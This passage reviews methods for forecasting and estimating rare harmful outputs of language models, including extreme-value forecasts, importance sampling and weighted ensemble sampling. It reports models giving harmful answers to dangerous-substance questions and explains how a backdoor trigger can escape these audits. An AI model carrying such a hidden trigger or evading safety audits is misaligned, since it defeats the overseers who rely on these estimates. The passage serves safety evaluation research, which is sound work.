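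Their method converts each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores as a function of the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is typically $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The forecast for the highest probability is then 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a standard distribution to all the scores. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

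They also report that 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An auditor who relied on a single forecast could be badly misled. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a chosen risk level were more accurate, with average errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude.

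The method assumes that the most dangerous queries continue a trend visible among less dangerous ones, but a backdoor may not follow any trend. If one query in a million contains an exact trigger and the others are harmless, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also didn't test how the method performs when the kinds of queries change or when adversaries adapt to the model. An auditor can use the method to forecast the risk from more queries of the same kind, preferably reporting its past errors alongside the forecast.

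Measuring each elicitation probability can take thousands of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. When the model answered each question once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. To need fewer answers, they steered the model towards harmful answers and used importance sampling to correct for the steering. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But rewording a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording wasn't meant to get around the model's safeguards, so an estimate for one wording is unreliable for others.

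The steering requires examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written answers for which the model's internal activity suggests that the event is becoming more likely. Training a model to provide this guidance would be difficult because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, an event with probability $\mu$ appears only about once in $1/\mu$ ordinary attempts.

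*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they are like. Angell's and Liu's teams' methods mainly help with estimation, once someone has specified the event. They find rare answers to the prompts they are given, so they would miss a backdoor if none of those prompts contained its trigger.
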